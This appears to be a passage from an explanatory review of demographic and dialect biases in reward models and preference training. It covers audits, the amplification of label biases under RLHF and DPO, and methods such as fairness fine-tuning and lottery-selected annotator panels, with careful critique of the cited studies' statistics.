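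| Gender | 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. They suggest that the training data's labellers were spread unevenly across the world but more evenly across genders and education levels.

The figures for religion are the largest, but they depend on very few people. The analysis included three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, compared with 711 non-religious participants. With many small groups, chance alone can produce a large gap between the highest and lowest. Suppose a reward model's true rate of agreement is 60 percent for every group. An estimate based on 150 pairs of answers will typically be off by about 4 points. Two groups with 150 pairs each would differ by 4.5 points on average, but the highest and lowest of ten such groups would differ by about 12. With 10,000 pairs per group, the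 gap among ten groups would be about 1.5 points.

By the same reasoning, a perfectly fair reward model tested on groups of PRISM's sizes would by chance show disparities of roughly 7 points for religion, 5 for education, 2 for location and 1.5 for gender. The actual education disparities are no larger than that. The location disparities are more than twice what chance would produce, so they are better evidence of unfairness than the larger religion disparities.

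The significance tests also show that a large gap between groups can be weaker evidence of a real disparity than a small one. For the model RISE-Judge, a 10.1-point disparity by religion could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), whereas a 2.8-point disparity by age probably wasn't (p = 0.01). Even these tests overstate the certainty, because they treat every pair as independent evidence although a typical participant supplied dozens of pairs.

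PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so some of the gaps may come from the topics each group raised. Ruling this out would take a dataset in which every group judged the same answers.

Li and colleagues observe that larger models tend to be fairer, but caution that differences in training data could explain this. The pattern is also weak. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had the highest average disparity across the nine attributes (6.6 points), and the largest model had the 16.1-point disparity by religion.

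### Scores for different viewpoints, and an attempted repair

Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o write short answers to controversial questions as members of each group, and compared the average rewards. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. By location, average rewards were highest for the United States (−5.30) and lowest for Latin America (−6.10). Answers written as a non-binary person scored about half a point below those written as a man or a woman.

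The widest gap in reward scores was between full-time workers (−5.28) and homemakers (−6.52). On the usual Bradley–Terry scale, the worker's answer would have about a 78 percent chance of being preferred. But a language model wrote the homemaker answers to sound like a homemaker, and no homemaker checked them. They may have scored lower because they were clichéd or written in a plainer style.

Li and colleagues looked for the same regional pattern in CIVICS, a collection of public statements on topics such as disability rights. They found significant differences between countries, which they took as confirmation. But the order differs between the two tests. North America outside the United States had nearly the highest score in the first test, while in CIVICS, Canada scored below every country except Australia, and well below Turkey and Singapore.

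To reduce these gaps, they developed a method called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It starts from a finished reward model and fine-tunes it on pairs of answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, written for different groups in response to the same question. Training minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

where $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $\theta_0$ their original values. The first term pulls the two scores together, and the second keeps the model close to its original state. The table shows the average agreement disparity in points, followed by the percentage of standard test pairs that each model ranked correctly:

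| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement disparity | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

Disparity fell by more than 40 percent in both models, but Li and colleagues report that the models' ability to judge responses also fell by 8 percent. The Llama model's average accuracy across the four categories dropped from 90.9 to 82.3 percent, so its error rate nearly doubled.

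Some of the improvement in fairness could come from the reward model's loss of accuracy, because lower overall agreement leaves less room for gaps between groups. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the model had previously matched poorly, which suggests a real benefit too. But they tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the best result on the test data, which makes the method look better than it would on new data. FaRM also treats any difference in score between two groups' answers as bias, even if one answer is worse.

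### Whose survey answers the scores resemble

Polling organizations ask large samples of people the same questions, which avoids the problem of each participant writing their own prompts. *Reward Model Perspectives* uses 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. The researcher had seven public reward models score every answer option, then converted the scores for each question into probabilities:

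$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

The researcher compared these probabilities with the shares of people in each of 60 demographic groups who chose each answer. For answers that run along a scale, such as "very good" to "very bad", the match score is $1 - W/(N-1)$, which equals 1 when the two distributions are identical. Here $N$ is the number of options, and $W$ measures how much probability would have to move along the scale, and how far, to make the distributions identical.

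The reward models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 were also among the closer matches, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the weaker ones. Developers often hire educated annotators, as OpenAI apparently did for InstructGPT, so a reward model that simply absorbed such annotators' opinions should match graduates best.

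The finding about education is less secure than the one about income. The researcher measured how similarly the seven models ranked the groups, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity. Three of the seven models also came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so they may share features that independently built models would not.

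The method can also count a reward model's equal scores as agreement with a group. Suppose a reward model gives four answers to a question the same score, so each gets a probability of 25 percent. One group's answers are spread almost evenly, at 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, and another's are concentrated, at 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent. The match is 0.95 for the first group and 0.65 for the second, although the reward model does not rank any answer above another. If less educated respondents gave more varied answers, the reward models could appear to match their opinions for this reason alone. Comparing only how the reward models and each group rank the answers would avoid the problem.

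The researcher also tried telling the reward models whose opinion to represent by adding a statement such as "I was born as a female" to the prompt. This had little effect, and most models matched the named group better without it. So a developer can't count on making a reward model represent a particular user just by describing that user in the prompt.

### Stereotypes and benchmark scores

Reasonable people differ on some of the opinions in these surveys. Stereotypes allow a more direct test, because there is generally no good reason for a reward model to favour them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) used 2,123 sentence pairs from StereoSet, each with one continuation of a short text that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The study examined five leading reward models in detail and ran the full set of tests on 27.

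The leading models tended to score the anti-stereotypical sentence higher on race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher on gender and profession. These opposite tendencies nearly cancelled out when averaged, so a model could have an overall bias score near zero while favouring gender stereotypes.

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether the model scores the better of two responses higher. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52) more often, but stereotypes about gender less often (−0.37). The result for religion is especially uncertain because it is based on only 78 pairs, compared with 242 for gender.

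In safety tests, discrimination was the category in which four of the five leading reward models most often failed to score the safe response above the unsafe one. Two of them ranked 76 percent of these pairs correctly, compared with at least 90 percent of pairs involving hazardous information.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that an audit's results can depend heavily on the wording of its prompts. On one set of everyday moral judgements, the 70-billion-parameter model INF-ORM chose correctly 39 percent of the time when the prompt was a fixed, general question and 99.6 percent of the time when the prompt gave explicit instructions. An auditor who had tried only the general question might have concluded that the model could not make such judgements reliably.

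### African American Language

A reward can also disadvantage people because of how they write, whatever their opinions. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, with White Mainstream English (the paper's term).

One audit used a computer program to translate 1,843 RewardBench prompts, along with a better and a worse response to each, into African American Language. The program first applied ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is", and then respelled words to reflect pronunciation. All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the translated text, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

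One prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. With the original wording, the reward model gave a higher score to a refusal. When the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave a higher score to a response that included the number. In another case, rewording the prompt changed a different model's preference from a response that recommended seeing a health professional to one that offered to interpret blood test results.

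Mire and colleagues assumed that the better response remained better after translation, but no speakers of African American Language compared the translated responses. Speakers had earlier judged the translation's grammar rules acceptable at least 91 percent of the time. Students who spoke the dialect rated the respelled text 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.0 for sounding natural. Some of the lost accuracy might therefore come from awkward or unfamiliar spelling rather than the dialect itself. Researchers could check this by adding an equal number of meaningless misspellings to the original text.

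The same doubt applies to a second finding. When Mire and colleagues compared each response's scores before and after translation, all 17 models clearly favoured the mainstream version. They repeated the test on 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, that people had written in African American Language, each paired with a mainstream version also written by a person. This time, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference.

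Mire and colleagues attribute the mixed result partly to the tweets, which have no prompt and so are unlike the text that reward models usually score. The machine translation could equally have exaggerated the preference in the first test. Chatbot responses written by speakers of the dialect would help settle the question.

The 17 models also scored a mainstream reply above one translated into African American Language when the prompt was in African American Language. Training a chatbot on such a reward would encourage it to answer these users in mainstream English. Some of them may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They argue that speakers of the dialect should decide whether chatbots use it.

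### Changing only the demographic detail in a prompt

The dialect test changed the responses along with the prompts. A cleaner comparison keeps the response identical and changes one word about the person in the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues did this in October 2026 with Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters (*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*).

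Demir and colleagues adapted real user requests into pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. A language model sorted the pairs, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. The test used only pairs where the race or gender should make no difference, such as a request for cooking instructions. A small chat model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored every response with both versions of the prompt. The researchers left out responses that mentioned race or gender, so the response text was the same for both versions.

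| | Race: white minus black | Gender: male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Share of comparisons higher under the white or male prompt | 69% | 74% |
| Difference for responses written to the white or male prompt | +0.33 | +0.38 |
| Difference for responses written to the black or female prompt | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The same response scored higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Most of this gap has no effect on training, because the training method that Demir and colleagues used compares only responses to the same prompt. If every response to a prompt about a woman loses 0.24 points, their order stays the same.

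Responses written for the white prompt scored 0.33 points higher under that prompt than under the black prompt, while responses written for the black prompt scored only 0.15 higher under the white prompt. Half the difference between these gains, about 0.09, is a bonus that a response receives under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. The reward model therefore favours slightly different responses depending on the person described, even when the request is the same.

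The effect is small. If a response written for a man and one written for a woman were otherwise equally good, the reward model would give the one written for the man a 54 percent chance of being preferred under the male prompt and a 46 percent chance under the female prompt. Reinforcement learning can magnify a small but consistent difference, and Demir and colleagues then trained a language model using these scores.

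They tested only one reward model and two pairs of words. They also had no version of the prompt without a demographic detail, so the results can't show whether the reward model raises scores for white and male prompts or lowers them for the others. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested more widely for a similar problem in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They found that short additions indicating race or gender shifted preferences in reward models trained on various public datasets, regardless of architecture. Adding modified examples to the training data reduced the effect.

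### Whether the preference data caused the disparities

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, called the base model. They then train it on preferences, so an unequal score could come from either stage. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the base model has a lasting effect on the reward model.

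In one audit, researchers had ten leading reward models score a large set of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used psychological word lists that class words about freedom, success and ability as "agency", and words about love, family and friendship as "communion". Reward models built on Meta's Llama scored agency words relatively higher, and those built on Google's Gemma scored communion words relatively higher. An earlier comparison looked at a Llama model and a Gemma model that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Llama model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma model gave its top scores to variations of "Love".

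Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before being trained as reward models. When they trained reward models from both on identical data, they found the difference surprisingly durable as the amount of data grew. They measured values, not fairness between groups. But if some groups care more than others about family or independence, the choice of base model could affect how well a learned reward suits them.

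The audit by Li and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the two causes. It includes two pairs of reward models that share a base model but learned from different preference data, and one pair that learned from the same data but has different base models. These are their agreement disparities in percentage points:

| Attribute | Same base (Mistral 7B): RM-Mistral, Eurus | Same base (Llama 3 8B): FsfairX, ArmoRM | Same data: GRM-Llama, GRM-Gemma |
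|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 5.1, 3.1 | 4.4, 2.0 | 4.6, 5.0 |
| Employment | 4.5, 4.1 | 3.6, 5.3 | 3.5, 3.2 |
| Location | 8.1, 5.1 | 7.3, 5.6 | 6.2, 5.8 |
| Religion | 14.9, 9.9 | 10.0, 8.4 | 12.7, 7.8 |
| English proficiency | 11.1, 6.6 | 9.0, 8.4 | 7.4, 10.4 |
| Marital status | 2.2, 5.1 | 2.0, 2.9 | 2.3, 7.3 |

Li and colleagues cite RM-Mistral and Eurus as evidence that the preference data can change fairness substantially. These models' disparities differ by an average of 2.5 points across all nine attributes. However, the two models with the same data differ by nearly as much, 2.4 points, so the base model seems to matter too.

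The results differ for age, employment and location, the three attributes on which every group had more than 40 people. Here the two models with the same preference data differ by only about 0.4 points, while each pair with the same base model differs by nearly 2. This suggests that the preference data matters more than the base model, at least where the measurements are most reliable. But only one pair shares preference data, and those two models also differ in size and training method. Two models can also have equal disparities while serving different groups badly.

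Even when a disparity comes from the preference data, the annotators' backgrounds may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and candidate responses. All four models in the same-base pairs learned partly from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the judgements, so an uneven pool of human annotators can explain only some of what they learned.

A reward model that looks fairer in one audit can do worse in another. Eurus had smaller disparities than RM-Mistral by location, ethnicity and religion, but it lost 4 points of accuracy on African American Language, while RM-Mistral lost 2, a drop that was not statistically significant.

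The findings may not apply to today's leading chatbots. The audited reward models are public and mostly small, and those in *Reward Model Perspectives* date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the reward models behind their main products, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them.

To isolate the effect of who labels the data, researchers would need to train reward models from the same base model, prompts and responses, and vary only whose judgements they used. They could then measure how much each group agrees with the resulting models. Ali and colleagues came closest by training the same language models on different groups' ratings, but they didn't have members of those groups judge the results.

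## What happens when a model is trained against the reward

A reward model's scores affect users only after a developer trains a language model on them. That training can turn a modest difference in scores into a very large difference in what the model writes. The effect depends on how strongly the developer penalizes drift from the starting model and on what that model already tended to write.

### How a gap in scores grows

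Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest score. If 51 percent of annotators prefer A and 49 percent prefer B, A scores slightly higher and the policy never writes B. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for leaving the reference model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the quantity that training maximizes as $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never below zero, so the total is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. For two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels:

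$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

For the 80 to 20 split, with equal starting odds, the trained model's odds are $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. That gives the 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 mentioned earlier for penalty weights of 1 and 0.5, and about a million to 1 at 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would write the less popular response, again with equal starting odds:

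| Annotators who prefer B | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 0.0001% |

DPO has the same best policy, so the same figures apply to it. These figures describe the end point of training, so a developer who stops early will see a smaller effect.

### The reference model's own tilt

At a weight of 1, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split only because both responses started out equally likely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that real reference models rarely make both responses equally likely, and that the formula multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds from the reward. The result is therefore skewed even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

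Suppose the reference model writes response B 5 percent of the time and A the rest, and 20 percent of people prefer B. At a weight of 1, the odds of B are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.013$$

so the trained model writes B about 1.3 percent of the time. A lower weight makes B rarer still. A higher one only moves it back towards 5 percent, so no setting gets it to 20. The starting tilt can also help a minority. If the reference model had written B 80 percent of the time, the trained model would write it half the time, although only one person in five prefers it.

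In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a minority's preferences almost disappear from the output. To see how likely this is, they had two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write two responses to each prompt. The reference model's relative probability for one response over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

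That doesn't necessarily mean whole viewpoints were about to vanish. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, because a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks rapidly as the response gets longer. Suppose a model recommends coffee half the time, always in the same three words, and tea half the time, in a thousand equally likely longer phrasings. Each tea response is a thousand times less probable than the coffee response, yet the model recommends both drinks equally often. A better test would group responses by what they recommend.

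### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the trained model reproduce the reward's preferences exactly. They proved that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, only one works. Training should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The added term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so the reference model no longer affects it. In the example above, B's probability would rise from 5 percent to 20 percent.

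This version produced poor text. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model that has never seen them may not score them low. The Llama model sometimes repeated "thank" over and over. Perplexity, which measures how hard text is to predict and is usually low for natural writing, was 2,344 for OPT, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The researchers therefore applied the entropy term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

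Xiao and colleagues measured how far the trained model's preference between two responses diverged from the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match. At a penalty weight of 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT, using the best setting for each. They highlight a larger improvement of 41 percent for OPT, but that result uses a weight of 0.1. They divide the reward scores by the weight before comparing preferences, so at 0.1 an 80 to 20 split becomes a target of about a million to one. They argue that this division may correct for a poorly calibrated reward model.

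The improvement had drawbacks. In the best Llama run at a weight of 1, responses grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or parts of words) and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the text became less varied, although the method is meant to encourage variety.

Matching also has a limit that better engineering wouldn't remove. Suppose 80 percent of users prefer A and 20 percent prefer B, and the model writes A and B in those proportions whoever is asking. People who prefer B still get A four times out of five. Across all users, people would get the answer they prefer 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if the model always wrote A. The minority gains something, but less than it would from a model that adapted its answers to each user's preference. Xiao and colleagues recommend matching only for questions of opinion or taste, where no single answer is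 correct.

### Biases planted in the labels

Researchers can test for amplification by planting a known bias in the labels and looking for it in the trained model. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) signed each response in a public dataset with a first name that American readers associate with women or men and with black or white people. It then simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured woman-coded and black-coded names, though a third leaned towards white-coded names.

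When two responses differed only in whether the name was black-coded or white-coded, the black-coded one won about 67 percent of the time. The reference model had signed with each kind of name about equally often. After DPO, this is how often the models used the favoured names:

| | Woman-coded, before | Woman-coded, after | Black-coded, before | Black-coded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | 96.4% | 51.7% | 99.1% |
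| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 46.5% | 96.7% | 52.1% | 98.6% |

In the smaller model, a two-to-one preference in the labels became more than a hundred to one in the output. The formula for the best policy gives an increase of that size when the penalty weight is about 0.15. The names that a third of the annotators favoured almost disappeared, which is as clear a case of preference collapse as any in these studies.

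Training did not always amplify real annotators' preferences in this way. Ferrara and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, whose 227 annotators preferred longer responses roughly 73 percent of the time and responses with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) about as often. DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens, but the share with formatting rose only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the variation between training runs. A signature is also unusually easy to learn, because it depends on a single name and nothing else in the response has to change.

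In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) introduced a bias closer to a real decision. Their models had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to a person whose name and pronouns indicated a gender. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels that went against the stereotype, trained neural reward models on the result, and fine-tuned language models on the responses those reward models scored highest. The more labels they flipped, the more often the language models recommended the stereotypical job. The models also made more stereotypical film recommendations, although the fine-tuning had involved only jobs.

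### A tilt that nobody planted

The reward model that Demir and colleagues had audited gave slightly higher scores to responses written for the person described. They used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on pairs of prompts where race or gender should have made no difference.

The model became more helpful by the reward model's standard, but it also treated the two groups less alike. The gap widened on a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Three AI judges compared the model's open-ended answers and gave lower marks on all four criteria: whether the answers gave the same advice, used the same tone, assumed the same level of ability, and avoided irrelevant remarks about race or gender.

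The researchers swapped the demographic words in each response so they could score both groups' responses under the same prompt. Before training, the two sets scored almost equally. After training, the responses written for the group named in the prompt scored higher. This suggests that the model learned to write differently for each group because the reward model scored different answers higher for each.

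The change probably looked larger than it would have in an ordinary chat model, which would already treat groups somewhat differently before being trained against the reward. Demir and colleagues had first fine-tuned their model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person, to minimize such differences, and they describe the result as even-handed but unhelpful.

### Dialects, languages and national opinions

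An earlier study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), separated the effect of preference training from that of the fine-tuning before it. It compared four released chat models from 2023, each with 7 billion parameters, with their base models and any intermediate versions the developers had released.

The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English, and the language model had to guess the word from the transcript. The base models guessed correctly 5 to 8 percent of the time. The finished models did better on all three dialects, but the gap between them grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.

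Most of that gap came from fine-tuning on example answers. In one case, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Preference training afterwards had much smaller effects. It significantly helped American English in one model and made no significant difference in another.

Performance in other languages mostly improved, even though the developers had aimed at English. In a reading test covering nine languages, scores rose in most and never fell significantly. Results were more mixed when the models had to find answers in a passage. Two of the four chat models improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine, and all four got worse in Bengali. The fine-tuning data is again the most likely explanation. About 13 percent of the examples for Tülu, one of the successful models, were in languages other than English,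 mostly by accident, but only 71 examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's examples were 99.9 percent English.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. After training, every model moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. The Llama 2 base model had matched Nigerians better than Americans by 2.5 points, and the chat model matched Americans better by 3.5. These results don't establish that American annotators caused the shift, because GPT-4, not people, supplied the preferences for three of the four chat models, and Meta didn't release the intermediate version of the fourth, Llama 2 Chat, that would separate the effects of the two training stages.

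A biased reward doesn't always produce a biased model. Ryan and colleagues had the reward model behind the chat model Starling score every country as an answer to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average it put the United States above 99.4 percent of other countries, and its ranking closely followed American opinion polls. Yet Starling itself ranked countries much like the base model it came from, and hardly at all like the reward model. The researchers suggest that such questions came up too seldom in training for the reward to change the answers. The bias that Gaebler and colleagues planted did spread to a new subject, but recommending a film to a named person is very similar to recommending a job.

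### From image preferences to videos

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, made the most complete attempt to trace a bias from the labels to the finished model, in this case a video generator. They started with two public datasets in which people chose the better of two images. They examined reward models that developers had already trained on these datasets, then used each one to tune the same video generator. They tested the generator with prompts about 42 everyday activities, such as baking or fishing, that never mentioned gender. Three AI models classified the people in the videos.

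| Stage | HPDv2 dataset and HPSv2.0 reward | Pick-a-Pic dataset and PickScore reward |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices between images of a man and a woman | Favoured men in 18 of 26 activities | Favoured women in 11 of 18 activities |
| Reward for images of men minus reward for images of women | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Videos showing men (90% before tuning) | 96% | 69% |

The reward differences are in standard deviations. HPSv2.0 and PickScore were both built from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, which had a difference of −0.07. HPSv2.0's strong preference for men therefore came from its later training, while PickScore's difference stayed close to CLIP's. A third reward model, HPSv2.1, whose training data is unreleased, had a difference of −0.10 and reduced the share of men to 61 percent. PickScore and HPSv2.1 made the videos more balanced because they slightly favored women, and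 the generator already showed mostly men.

The lean has the same direction at every stage, but its size is not consistent. A lean of about −0.1 in the reward changed the videos more than a lean of +0.60 did, even allowing for how little room the share of men had to rise. Something besides the measured preference probably affected the videos, and the researchers didn't tune the generator with a neutral reward for comparison. The first stage is also weak evidence, since 11 of 18 activities could easily be chance.

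A second experiment provides firmer evidence that labels can cause the change. Cai and colleagues built 2.94 million pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same thing, and trained one reward model on labels that always favoured the man and another on labels that always favoured the woman. Tuning the generator with the first raised the share of men in its videos to 98 percent, and tuning with the second lowered it only to 65 percent. The generator's original bias towards men evidently persisted, much as the theory predicts for language models.

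The results for ethnicity were different. White people appeared in most of the videos when the prompt didn't specify an ethnicity, but none of the reward models favored any ethnic group by much. Cai and colleagues' scores are supposed to measure how far each group is from an equal share of one-seventh, but that would give some groups a share below zero. The scores add up only if the equal share is calculated among the groups that appeared at all. On that reading, White people made up 89 percent before tuning and 87, 93 and 88 percent after tuning with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Black and East Asian people, who had made up about 1 and 2 percent, disappeared entirely with the first two. The score for White overrepresentation still fell with those two rewards, from 0.64 to 0.37 and 0.43.

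### Changes in output and harm to users

All of these experiments measured what a model produces. None of the researchers followed users to find out whether people in some group were harmed by how a developer had trained the model, whether by getting worse advice, making worse decisions or giving up on a useful tool. Ali and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on different groups' ratings, also relied on an AI judge. Audits of reward models give even less direct evidence of harm, since users never see a reward.

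The word-guessing test comes closest to a direct test, because it used real people's speech and had correct answers. But the speakers were playing a game with each other, not asking a chatbot for help. A direct test would give people from several groups the same practical task, such as working out which benefits they qualify for, and randomly assign each person to use the model from before or after preference training.

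Without such tests, the likely harm depends on the task. A skewed job recommendation could matter a lot if people followed it, while a skewed choice of signature would hardly matter. The direction of the skew isn't predictable either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six recent models, from families including GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three tasks. It detected 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. It suggests that safety training may have overcorrected, but has no direct evidence for this.

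Findings on dialect suggest the opposite. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests that preference training and similar methods may suppress bias when a user's race is stated but leave it in place when only the user's dialect hints at it, so that some users get poorer service. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested gave a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to one in African American English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. When the models had to choose between two continuations, most models picked standard English, but Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63 percent of the time. Standard English dominates the text that language models first learn from, so the preference may well predate any training on a reward.

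## Ways of correcting the reward, and what they cost

A developer who finds that a reward works badly for some groups can change who supplies the labels, how training fits the reward to those labels, or how the language model learns from the reward. Researchers have tried all three. Nearly all of their methods require knowing which group each annotator or user belongs to, and many of the drawbacks follow from this requirement.

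### Choosing annotators by lottery

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends recruiting annotators the way a survey company recruits respondents, by defining the population, setting quotas, and using several channels to reach people one channel would miss. A developer who already has the labels can instead choose among the existing annotators. Sana, Wu and Wells did this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) using sortition, the kind of lottery used to select members of citizens' assemblies.

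One attempt to build a panel that resembled American adults drew on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The panel had quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A category that covers 20 percent of Americans had to make up between 18 and 22 percent of the panel. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members.

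Many panels of that size would qualify, so an algorithm gives each one a probability of being drawn. It sets the probabilities so that the person least likely to get a seat has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. Two people with the same seven characteristics have equal chances. The researchers then drew one panel and trained only on its members' preferences. In a second version, they kept everyone's labels but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn. Both versions average each person's comparisons first, so someone who made 100 comparisons doesn't count more for that reason than someone who made 10.

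Sana and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each set of labels. They tested the models on 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers, with 4 points for first place and 0 for last.

| Training labels | Annotators | Preference pairs | Average points |
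|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (original model) | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the one trained on everyone 62 percent of the time. The weighted version won only 52 percent.

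The second figure is a reason to doubt the explanation for the first. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version's training objective equals the panel version's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. If the panel's demographic make-up explained its success, weighting should have worked about as well. Even the weighted version's small gain could come from counting each person equally, which the unweighted training didn't do.

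Repetition may explain part of the panel's advantage. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each of its pairs about 20 times, and the full dataset's model only about twice. The researchers also tried stopping the panel's model earlier, when its parameters had changed about as much as the others'. The ranking stayed the same, but the panel's model had still trained on each pair about 12 times. The result may also depend on which people the lottery happened to select. The researchers got the same ranking with two smaller models, but they report training on only one panel, and their error margins don't cover the variation between panels.

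The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. The quotas also apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right shares of Black people and of women but too few Black women. The test measured how well a model fits principles that a cross-section of Americans approved, not how well it serves any particular group.

A lottery can't select people who never joined the pool, and weighting helps only a little when few members of a group joined. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators belong to a group that makes up 10 percent of the population. To give the group 10 percent of the total weight, each member must count 11 times as much as each annotator outside it. The weighted average of everyone's labels is then about as uncertain as an average from 550 equally weighted people, and the group's share of it still depends on ten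 individuals.

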